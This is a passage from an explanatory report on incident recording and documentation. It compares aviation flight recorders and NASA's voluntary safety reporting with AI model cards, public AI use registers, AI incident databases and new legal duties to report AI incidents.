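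The NTSB's letter also explains why the list omitted these measurements. For decades, many accidents had involved sudden changes in wind, aircraft running off the end of the runway, or crews flying a working aircraft into the ground. Investigators needed to know how the aircraft was moving, so the FAA required recorders to capture speed, altitude and acceleration. Fewer accidents had involved a loss of directional control. A list based on past accidents can omit the measurements needed to investigate a new kind of accident.

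Even the longer lists allowed airlines to record either the pilot's control or the surface it moves, if one could be worked out from the other. That is reasonable as long as the connection between them works, but in the 737 the connection was the suspected fault. The same problem would arise with the housing office's misdirected email if a log recorded the address the agent gave the email tool but not the address the tool used, because the log would then show no sign of a faulty autocomplete function.

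### Paying for the missing measurements

On an older aircraft, each sensor needs its own wire to the recorder, and the NTSB estimated that each extra measurement would cost about $1,000. Upgrading the whole system would cost $25,000 to $70,000 per aircraft, which the NTSB calculated as less than seven cents per passenger over ten years. Adding measurements is cheaper on newer aircraft because many sensors share a data line.

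The NTSB wanted the flight recorder on every 737 upgraded by the end of 1995. In *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997), the FAA accepted the need for the measurements but rejected the date, because it would have grounded many aircraft and might have forced airlines to upgrade them twice. It gave airlines until August 2001. The manufacturer Embraer argued that recording either the controls or the surfaces was still enough on aircraft with conventional controls. The FAA replied that past investigations supported recording both, and that a value calculated from other measurements may depend on too many variables to establish a cause.

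In 1999 the NTSB asked for 737s to record still more data, including the state of the yaw damper and the force on the pedals. According to FAA (2008), the agency then proposed three new measurements for all 737s, but estimated that adding the equipment to older models would cost $160,000 to $425,000 each. Meanwhile, it had ordered airlines to replace the rudder system by November 2008. An airline association counted nine rudder events in about 57 million flight hours between 1991 and 1999, and none in about 74 million hours after that. The final rule applied only to 737s built after August 2000, which already recorded the new measurements.

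The FAA had also ordered changes to the rudder system in 1997, almost two years before the NTSB announced its conclusion. An organisation can sometimes repair several suspected faults without knowing which one caused the accident. This reduces the harm done by a missing field, but only if the true cause is among them.

Recorders have also continued to fail because of lost electrical power. In September 1998, both recorders on Swissair flight 111 stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea off Nova Scotia, which Grossi describes as one of many such cases. Investigators then asked for recorders with their own ten-minute power supply. A measurement can also be altered before the recorder stores it. FAA's *Filtered Flight Data* (2010) prohibits airlines from filtering certain sensor signals unless they can show how to reconstruct the original data accurately.

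### How a pilot's report reaches NASA

A different accident showed the need for reports from people. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

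The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its power to punish people would have discouraged them from trusting the system.

Anyone can report a safety problem, on paper or online. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have separate forms, each with space to describe the event in their own words. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to continue collecting reports, estimates that a form takes about 30 minutes. That is long for a voluntary form, so people probably don't use the system just because reporting is quick.

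According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks whether a report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still in it. Otherwise, an analyst can use the strip on the form that identifies the reporter to contact them for missing details. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved.

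A follow-up call lets NASA ask a question that matters for one event without putting it on everyone's form. The analyst has to ask it before NASA returns the identification strip. Returning the strip protects the reporter but leaves the record less complete, because nobody can go back to the reporter if a similar event a year later raises a new question.

Analysts look for hazards and send alerts to organisations that can deal with them. Selected reports go into a public database with the reporters' narratives and categories the analysts assign. Reporters therefore don't have to classify events themselves, which was a common source of error in England's hospital reports.

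### The limits of the penalty waiver

A pilot who reports breaking a rule may avoid punishment. The FAA does not use ASRS reports as evidence in its own enforcement cases, apart from those about crimes and accidents. If it learns of the violation from another source, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
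- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip provides that proof. The waiver gives pilots a reason to report soon after the event, when they are more likely to remember the details. NASA removes names so that the report doesn't identify people to blame.

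In General Aviation News (2012), Connell of ASRS called immunity the big incentive and said that prosecuting people for what they reported would have doomed the system from the beginning. A Transportation Research Board publication from around 2000 also describes immunity as a strong motive, but notes that people report events that broke no rule as well. ASRS combines immunity with confidentiality and an independent recipient, so its totals can't show how many reports each of the three brings in.

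### Ten thousand reports a month

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 2,600 around 2000, and had received more than 2.3 million by April 2026. Most reports now come through airlines and other partners rather than directly from the person who wrote them. Based on 2025 figures, NASA expected these partners to forward 107,100 of the 126,000 reports it would receive in a year, or 85%. Employees fill in their company's own form, and the company sends selected fields to NASA electronically. NASA still counts 30 minutes for each report, but the employee does not have to write a second one. The growth in reports may therefore owe as much to this arrangement as to greater willingness to report.

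Reading the reports is also expensive. NASA pays a contractor about $3 million a year to process them, or roughly $24 per report. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

The number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is. People choose whether to report, and NASA does not verify what they write, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. If pilots file twice as many reports about one airport as about another, the first may be more dangerous, busier, or used by pilots who report more readily. The National Academies explain that valid statistical conclusions about a population require a sample chosen by probability. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often treat the database as if it were such a sample.

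Whether people report also depends on what they gain from it. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 53% of the reports in February 2026, and air traffic controllers filed only 3%. Controllers have a separate reporting programme, and those it covers do not get the waiver described above. Controllers' small share of reports therefore does not show that they see fewer problems.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes a programme for charter operators in which monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that the fall might reflect better weather, safer flying and better training, but also that fewer people might be taking part. In its later *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, it promised to watch for "reporting fatigue".

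For some events, other records make it possible to estimate how many reports are missing. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate by Dolbeer that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's systems. US hospitals captured a far smaller share of patient harm, but a bird strike is easier to recognise than a harmful treatment, and few pilots would expect to be blamed for one. At least ten smaller systems also add reports to the main one, so an event that one person doesn't report may still reach the database through someone else.

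### Europe's mandatory fields

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) makes reporting compulsory for many aviation events and specifies the fields that a record must contain. Every record needs 13 fields, which cover a headline, the organisation responsible, a file number and status, the date and place, the class and category of the event, a narrative and its language, the type of event and a risk classification. Records of events involving an aircraft need another 14, including its model, registration, operator, route and phase of flight. Further fields apply to air traffic control, airports, damage and injuries.

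The regulation places the duty on the organisations and authorities that enter reports in their databases. They can look up an aircraft's serial number or weight class themselves, so much of this work does not fall on the pilot or mechanic. An authority that has not received a piece of information may enter "unknown", but it should avoid doing so where possible and add the answer later.

No published study appears to measure how often these fields have real content. Counting blank fields would miss every field marked "unknown". Most of the 27 fields only identify or classify the event, so an explanation of why it happened would have to come mainly from the narrative.

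The European Union also protects people who report. National authorities must not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they know about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not penalise staff for what they reported. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. Anyone who requests data from the EU's central database must agree to use it only for flight safety and not to assign blame.

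### Recorders and reports for AI

Like a flight recorder, an agent's trace takes no effort from the person using the system. It should also be cheaper to extend, because requests and tool results already pass through software, much as sensor readings on a newer aircraft already pass along a shared line. Recording more of them usually requires no equivalent of the $1,000 sensor and its wiring. The FAA's main argument for a short list is therefore weaker for AI, although privacy and the effort of reading long records are still reasons to limit what is recorded.

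Automatic recording can still depend on trust where it is optional. In 1987, the FAA wanted to encourage operators who did not have to carry cockpit voice recorders to install them anyway, so it promised not to use the recordings to fine them or take away their licences. An AI company that expects its logs to be used against it has a similar reason to record less or delete logs sooner.

Wei and Heim studied reports written by people in nine industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. Companies will admit fewer mistakes to a regulator that fines them for what they admit. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, one for voluntary reports and another that can lead to audits or penalties. Aviation does roughly this, since the FAA can still pursue violations it discovers without ASRS.

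The ASRS waiver would be harder to copy. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their licences, but an office worker who lets an agent email the wrong person usually has no licence. That worker is more likely to fear punishment from a manager, so the European ban on penalties from employers is the closer model.

AI investigators will need both kinds of record for the same reason aviation investigators do. The Saab's recorder showed that the crew had moved the power levers too far, but not why, so the NTSB examined the crew's performance and how the airline operated its aircraft.

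## Which parts of model cards and AI use registers are left blank

The writer of a model card or register entry has no event to describe, as a pilot filling in a safety report does, and often doesn't know who will read the record. Nothing stops working if a field is left empty. But most of these records are public, so researchers have been able to count the empty fields.

### What the template asks for

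Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany any trained model that a developer releases. They were responding to faults that came to light only after release, such as commercial face analysis systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure can hide a fault like that, so they wanted developers to report results for each group of people and for combinations of groups. Their template has nine sections:

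- model details, such as the developer, date, version, type, licence and a contact
- intended uses and users, and uses that are out of scope
- factors that may affect performance, such as skin type or lighting
- the measures of performance
- the data used for evaluation
- the data used for training
- results for each group and combination of groups
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

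Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for readers ranging from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and people harmed by a model's output, who might use the card to seek a remedy. They don't list incident investigators, but some of the fields would be useful to them. The card includes the model's version partly so that readers can match known bugs to the right model. A list of out-of-scope uses would help an investigator judge whether a deployer had ignored a warning.

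The proposal also allowed for blanks from the start. It concedes that developers may be unable to describe their training data, and it does not ask companies to reveal proprietary methods.

### Four counts of the blanks

Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, adopted the model card as its standard documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on its site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Three-quarters of the cards had a section on training, but fewer than a fifth had one on limitations or evaluation.

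A program produced these figures by searching for keywords, so a card could count as covering a subject while containing little about it. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in the evaluation sections by topic and found results in only 27% of the sections, which would be about 4% of all cards. The true share may be higher if some developers put their results in tables.

In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read model cards and checked 39 elements for each of 500 models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. They found nothing about out-of-scope uses for 99% of the models, and nothing about bias, risks and limitations for 96%. For 23%, they could not work out what the model's output meant. A user of one of these models might get the answer "Label 0" and not know whether it meant positive or negative.

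In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (December 2025) reported much higher rates for 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, performance measures and the computing power it needs. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand why the model gives a particular output.

| Subject | All 32,111 cards, 2022 | The 100 most downloaded of those | 500 sentiment models, 2024 | 100 cards, 2025 |
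|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% | 32% (training data) | – |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% | 26% | Over 90% (measures) |
| Limitations or bias | 17% | 39% | 4% | About 60% (bias) |
| Out-of-scope uses | – | – | 1% | About 60% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% | – | – |
| Interpretability | – | – | – | About 20% |

The last column is not good evidence that cards have improved, because the two studies differ in method and sample. Mamirov and colleagues counted a passing mention as coverage and chose cards from a wide range of models. Kadasi and colleagues studied one kind of model, and most of their 500 had hardly any users, since the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads in the group they came from. Some information that appears to be missing may also be under a different heading. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about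 how to use a model.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, compared model cards from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies with ordinary documentation not labelled as model cards. They checked 132 documents for answers to 22 yes-or-no questions. For 18 of the questions, fewer than half of the documents had an answer. The Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the ordinary documentation.

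A blank field can make another field impossible to check. Kadasi and colleagues claim that 88% of developers who reported a score overstated their model's performance. But almost none of the cards identified the data behind the score, so the researchers had to test the models on substitute data from similar subject areas. Models often do worse on unfamiliar data, so a lower score there does not show that the original was false.

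### Effort, embarrassment or irrelevance

A developer may leave a field blank because filling it in is too much work, because they don't want to disclose the answer, or because the question doesn't apply. The template has no standard way to record the reason, so readers have to infer it from the pattern of blanks. The agent index by Staufer and colleagues, by contrast, uses separate labels for missing and inapplicable information.

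Writing a model card does not take long. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. To test whether the cards attracted users, Liang and colleagues compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, which had 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but a developer could reasonably conclude from these results that adding a card does not reliably increase downloads.

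Developers of widely used models tend to fill in more of their model cards. Kadasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a model's download ranking and the share of elements its card fully covered. They note that good documentation may attract users, or a large audience may lead developers to document a model properly.

The length of the answer required doesn't explain which fields are left blank. The out-of-scope field could be filled with just "Not for medical use", yet it was blank far more often than the field for training settings. Developers already have the training settings because they entered them for training, but to list bad uses they have to imagine what strangers might do with the model. Hugging Face's research with users found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write.

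It is harder to test whether developers leave blanks out of embarrassment. If they mainly did so to hide poor models, the worst-performing models should have the emptiest cards. Kadasi and colleagues found only a slight tendency towards this, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.18 in six of their seven tests and almost none in the seventh. This is a rough test, because a developer can fill in most of a card and still omit a damaging fact. Admitting limitations can also protect a developer. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning not to treat the output as a diagnosis.

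According to Mamirov and colleagues, large companies also leave out information because it could reveal training methods and data sources to competitors, and because it is hard to collect from engineering, safety and communications teams that work separately.

Some blanks are reasonable because the field doesn't apply to the model. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) selected 48 long cards from Hugging Face's most popular models, so these cards should be among the best available. The decision threshold field was blank in 45 of them. A decision threshold is the score above which a classifier answers yes, for example to whether a face is smiling. Many newer models generate text or images and have no such threshold.

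The field for results on combinations of groups was blank in 44 of the 48. It is harder to excuse this field as irrelevant, since Mitchell and colleagues designed the card largely to get those results published.

The best explanation for most of the pattern is that developers record what they already have. Building a model gives them its architecture, settings and overall scores, but reporting results for different groups requires extra tests, and describing limitations usefully requires someone to look for them. A shorter template would remove some irrelevant questions but would not supply this missing information.

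### Reminders and automatic writing

Bhat and colleagues built a tool, DocML, to remind developers of the missing subjects while they work. It displays the sections of a model card beside the developer's code, explains each one and links to good examples. It also warns of any empty sections before the developer exports the card. They tested it with 16 people who had experience building models, half of whom used the tool. All had read about model cards beforehand, and each spent about 40 minutes improving a model and its documentation.

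Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the eight without it did. This difference could easily be luck. If three of the sixteen would have written about ethics anyway, a random split would have put all three in the tool group one time in ten. Bhat and colleagues also caution that a laboratory is a poor place to study reminders, because they had just reminded all the participants about model cards.

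The test also measured accuracy. The researchers had planted three mismatches between the card and the code without telling the participants. The group with the tool corrected 9 of a possible 24, and the group without it corrected 10. A warning about an empty section does not indicate whether a completed section is wrong.

A reminder may also produce text of little value. In their review of 132 documents, Bhat and colleagues found some discussion of ethics in 35%, but concrete measurements in fewer than 10%. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but did not say which data or whether it had checked the result. By contrast, in its card for a model that detects people in images, Nvidia warned that the model might fail in specific conditions, such as when an object is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. Both entries would count as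 filled, but only Nvidia's would help someone investigate why a camera had missed a pedestrian.

Toma and colleagues had a language model write the whole card for each of the 48 models, using other files the developers had published with it, such as research papers and configuration files. The researchers then compared the blanks in these cards with those in the developers' own cards, which they had rearranged to fit the same template.

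| Field | Blank in the developers' cards (of 48) | Blank in the generated cards (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| How to cite the model | 14 | 28 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |
| Preparation of evaluation data | 36 | 20 |
| Preparation of training data | 20 | 7 |

Across all 32 fields, the number of blanks rose slightly, from 512 to 530 out of 1,536. The language model found some technical details that developers had left out of their cards, but it missed simpler facts, probably because developers had stated them only in the cards. It also depended heavily on research papers. When Toma and colleagues withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one, the language model left the citation field blank for all 26 and the training datasets field blank for 17.

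A panel of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 generated cards, and an average of 1.4 incorrect sections out of 34 in the other 22. The researchers did not check these results by hand. The panel had access only to the files that each card cited, so it could have accepted a statement that another file contradicted.

About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source. For the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, the generated card listed 80 input channels, citing the research paper, but the model's configuration file specified 128. An investigator relying on that card would have the wrong specification for the version in use. Another 23% were unsupported claims, including one about a model's language specialisation that was based only on the model's name.

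Filling in records automatically can therefore raise the fill rate without making the records more accurate. If nobody has tested a model's limits, no file contains the result, and a language model can only leave the field blank or write something plausible. Toma and colleagues asked a language model only to rearrange existing cards and told it not to add anything, but it still introduced unsupported content in 147 of 1,440 subsections, most often in descriptive ones such as intended users and ethical considerations.

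Suppose 17 of 100 model cards describe a limitation that the developer found by testing, and the other 83 leave that field blank. If a program fills the blanks with "may reflect biases in its training data", the share of cards with the field completed rises from 17% to 100%. Readers learn nothing new about any model, and they now have to work out which 17 entries are based on testing.

Automatic filling is more useful when the software measures what it records. In Liang and colleagues' study, 639 cards had an environmental section, and 542 of them got it from tools that train models and write part of the card automatically. Such a tool can track the emissions from the training it runs. Without those 542 cards, the fill rate for environmental impact would have been 0.3%.

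### What companies disclose about models and agents

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of count to companies, scoring 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use their models and what effects that use has.

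The average had been 58 a year earlier, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several others harder to meet. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* nevertheless says some companies have become much less transparent, including Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31. AI21 Labs offers clearer evidence of decline, since it published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

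The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may be asking for this information before they buy. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports for the index also scored considerably higher than those whose information Wan and colleagues had to find themselves.

A company's total score is of limited use to an investigator. Six of the 100 indicators would bear directly on an incident: the version-numbering system, the change log, the system prompt, the policy on keeping and deleting data, disclosure of security incidents, and disclosure of misuse. A company could score 94 without satisfying any of them. Wan and colleagues found, for example, that Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, and that one of the two it missed was the policy on keeping and deleting data.

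Total scores also depend on which fields an index counts. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to score public documents and put xAI among the leaders, with about 80%, in the same month that Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. Mamirov and colleagues based 45% of their score on safety evaluations and critical risks, while Wan and colleagues used 34 of their 100 indicators to cover the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing power. A company can publish a good deal about safety and risks but very little about those resources.

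Among AI agents, Staufer and colleagues found the most blanks for business products. Public information was missing for 66% of the safety fields on these agents, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Several companies share responsibility for many business products, with one supplying the model, another supplying the platform, and the customer setting up the agent. HubSpot, for example, cannot foresee every use of the agents its customers build, and those customers cannot inspect the underlying model, so there may be no single company that can fill in the whole record.

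An investigator would also want to know how much of an agent's actions a user can see. Ten of the 30 agents showed detailed traces with visible reasoning, and another six showed only a summary. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. A developer may keep fuller logs than it shows, but the firm that deploys an agent might have to ask for them after an incident.

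Websites that agents visit also keep logs, but these are useful only if they show that the visitor was an agent. Seven of the 30 products published stable identifiers that a website could check. Six used browser signatures like those of an ordinary Chrome user, so a shop's log might record an agent's purchase as a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed each request cryptographically, which would let the shop confirm where it came from.

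Asking developers to fill the gaps had little effect. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

### Public registers, journals and police reports

A model card describes a model that thousands of organisations may use. To find out who used the model and for what, an investigator needs a record kept by the user. Some governments now publish such records of their own AI use.

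A 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to publish annual inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five had given complete information on every use. The other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors, and some omitted required items such as the stage a project had reached. In an investigation, the project's stage can show whether a system was already in operation when the harm occurred.

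The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers more. An entry should identify the person responsible for a tool and describe the model, the data, the risks, the role of people in decisions and how to appeal. An investigator could compare the description of human review with what staff did. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that the register held only 33 records in January 2025. Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many tools departments were using. Better fields do not help if a tool is missing from the register, just as they do not help if an agent's log has no entry for an email.

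Scientific journals ask individual authors for a similar record, but few seem to provide one. He and Bu found 76 disclosures in 75,000 papers. The fields useful to an investigator would be the tool, its version and the passages or analyses it produced. If a paper cites a study that doesn't exist and its author disclosed using AI "to improve readability", an investigator can't tell from that whether the software invented the reference. That explanation would be more likely if the author had also disclosed using it to search the literature.

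California has a stricter rule for police reports written with AI. Some forces use software that drafts reports from body camera audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that one such product, Axon's Draft One, did not keep its drafts. Under California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, police forces must disclose in each report whether it was written partly or wholly with AI, and name the program used. The officer must sign an AI-written report to confirm that the facts are correct. The force must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and any footage or audio it drew on.

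Those last requirements could show where an error came from. Suppose a report states that a suspect threatened an officer, but nobody makes a threat in the recording. The signature would not show how the threat got into the report, but the first draft would. If the threat appears there, the software introduced it and the officer failed to remove it. Otherwise, someone added it later.

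## AI incident databases and official report forms

Model cards and registers describe AI systems, but rarely what has gone wrong with them. Researchers who study failures mostly use public databases, whose editors learn about incidents from the news. Some governments now require companies to report serious incidents on official forms.

### How the databases find incidents

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and attach the published reports that support it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. The editors rely mainly on media coverage, legal allegations and other public disclosures.

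The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also reviews voluntary submissions, but it covers more, including smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object that no AI application caused the smog. They found 1,009 incidents in AIAAIC and 759 in AIID in September 2024. The two databases use different definitions, so the higher total doesn't mean that AIAAIC is better at finding failures.

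The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents Monitor. The monitor uses software to search the websites of widely read news outlets for AI incidents and classify them. The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly.

All three therefore miss most incidents that nobody makes public. The housing office's misdirected email would probably not appear in any of them unless the tenant went to the press. AIID also depends heavily on a few volunteers and newspapers. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of AIID's 657 incidents by May 2024, and that 143 of its reports came from the Guardian. If one of those four people had stopped, the number of new incidents recorded could have fallen even if AI had become no safer.

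Incident totals also depend on what editors count as one incident. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it is to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family. The scandal also has no clear start date, because it is uncertain when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use.

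### What editors can learn about causes

A journalist can usually find out who suffered harm and which company supplied the system, but the exact version, its settings and its inputs are much harder to get. Paeth and colleagues note that some of this information exists but is unavailable to database editors, while some is lost because it was never logged or has been destroyed. A reporting law can require a company to disclose information it still has, such as the system's settings, but can't recover lost logs.

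Two groups of researchers have added detail to some of AIID's incidents. One group classified the harm in 214 incidents. The other used the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme to analyse what each system was for, how it worked and what technical fault may have caused the harm. This second group had covered 188 incidents, so only about a quarter of the database had an analysis of technical causes in 2024. Some of the remaining incidents don't need one, since a deepfake used to deceive voters, for example, may come from software that worked as intended.

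The GMF scheme deals with missing evidence by having annotators mark each fact as "known" or "potential". For each entry, the annotator also saves the relevant passage from the news report and explains the reasoning. Suppose a newspaper reports that a shop's cameras wrongly identified a customer as a thief. An annotator could mark face recognition as the known method, and poor lighting and unrepresentative training data as potential causes. If the shop later published its test results, an editor could change one cause to "known" and remove the other.

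Without those labels, a guess could enter the statistics as a finding. But counting only the known causes would also distort the statistics by favouring faults that are easy to see from outside. A misread road sign may be obvious from a video, but a change to a system prompt usually isn't.

The databases are also hard to combine. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI*, Agarwal and Nene found that AIID and AIAAIC share only six fields: ID number, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Only AIID has a field for the people harmed, and only AIAAIC has fields for the country, the sector and the system's name and purpose. In their paper on a standard schema, Agarwal and Nene no longer count AIAAIC as having a summary of each incident, which leaves five shared fields.

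Neither database has a basic field for the system's version, the severity of the incident or its cause. Someone who merged the two could count incidents by developer and year, but couldn't tell whether ten similar failures came from one faulty version or ten different ones.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD has tried to solve incompatible fields by creating a common form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 candidate criteria from AIID, the OECD's own monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems, and its portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 that they considered essential for describing an incident, for a total of 29.

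| Subject | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the incident and the report | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Harm | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| People affected, rights and principles | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Industry and scale of use | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Data | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Task and autonomy | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Perset and colleagues kept 6 of the 30 criteria about data, models and tasks (20%), and 23 of the other 58 (40%). Their first selection rule may have contributed to this difference. Both incident databases they drew on rely on news coverage, so the facts that recur across sources are likely to be ones journalists can find out. A field that is common for that reason can still be of little use in explaining a failure.

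The seven mandatory criteria are:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

Everything else is optional, including the date, the country, the system's name and version, the organisation that developed or deployed it, and the steps to reproduce the incident. Other optional questions cover whether the training data, the model or an interaction between several AI systems contributed.

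The short mandatory list makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in. A person harmed by a chatbot may not know which version was running, and requiring an answer would either turn that person away or produce guesses. Severity and type of harm have fixed lists of answers, so analysts can compare thousands of reports without reading every description, for example to count how many serious incidents involved psychological harm. The optional date is a weakness even for counting, because analysts can't assign an undated incident to a year. Missing system names also make it harder to notice when two people have reported the same event.

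The mandatory criteria are much less useful for finding causes. If the tenant in the housing office case filled in only those seven, her answers would be the same whichever of the five possible causes was the real one. She would describe the misdirected file, attach any correspondence she had, and select a type of harm. The question about the AI system's role offers choices such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", but she would have no way of knowing which was right, so her answer would be an opinion without the evidence needed to check it.

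Perset and colleagues recognise this limit. They suggest that authorities may need further guidelines for getting information about causes from people with privileged access, and they allow other organisations to make more criteria mandatory. They also planned to test the form by opening the OECD's monitor to public submissions. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an OECD article introducing the framework, still describes this as a plan. No published evaluation appears to show how many people have used the form, which optional fields they fill in, or whether anyone has used it to find an incident's cause.

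### What companies have to report

According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted laws requiring companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California followed in September. The United States has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021. The rules differ in how much information they require about the system and the cause of the incident.

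| Rule | Information about the system | Information about the cause | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (draft form) | Name, purpose, model, software version and several product numbers | The company's view of the likely cause, then its conclusions | 2 to 15 days |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The model involved | The chain of events, then an analysis that includes inputs and outputs | 2 to 15 days |
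| California's SB 53 | Whether the incident involved internal use of a model | No separate field | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| US vehicle crash order | Vehicle, automation version and whether the automation was on | A narrative and details such as the vehicle's movement before the crash | 5 days, or the following month for less serious crashes |

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the developers, to report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. They have up to 15 days in most cases, 10 for a death, and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice published with the draft form, says the duty was due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed related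 duties such as automatic logging.

The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when somebody detected it and when the provider realised that it had to be reported. An authority can use these dates to tell whether an incident went unnoticed or was noticed but not reported. The form also lets the provider send an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, so it doesn't have to know the cause within 15 days.

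Some of the form's fields suit a machine better than an online AI service. It has fields for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version, but no separate field for the system prompt, the input, the agent's permissions or its trace. A single text box covers what went wrong, its effects and its probable cause. The final report adds the provider's conclusions about root causes. An authority would therefore learn the provider's explanation, but might have to request the logs to check it.

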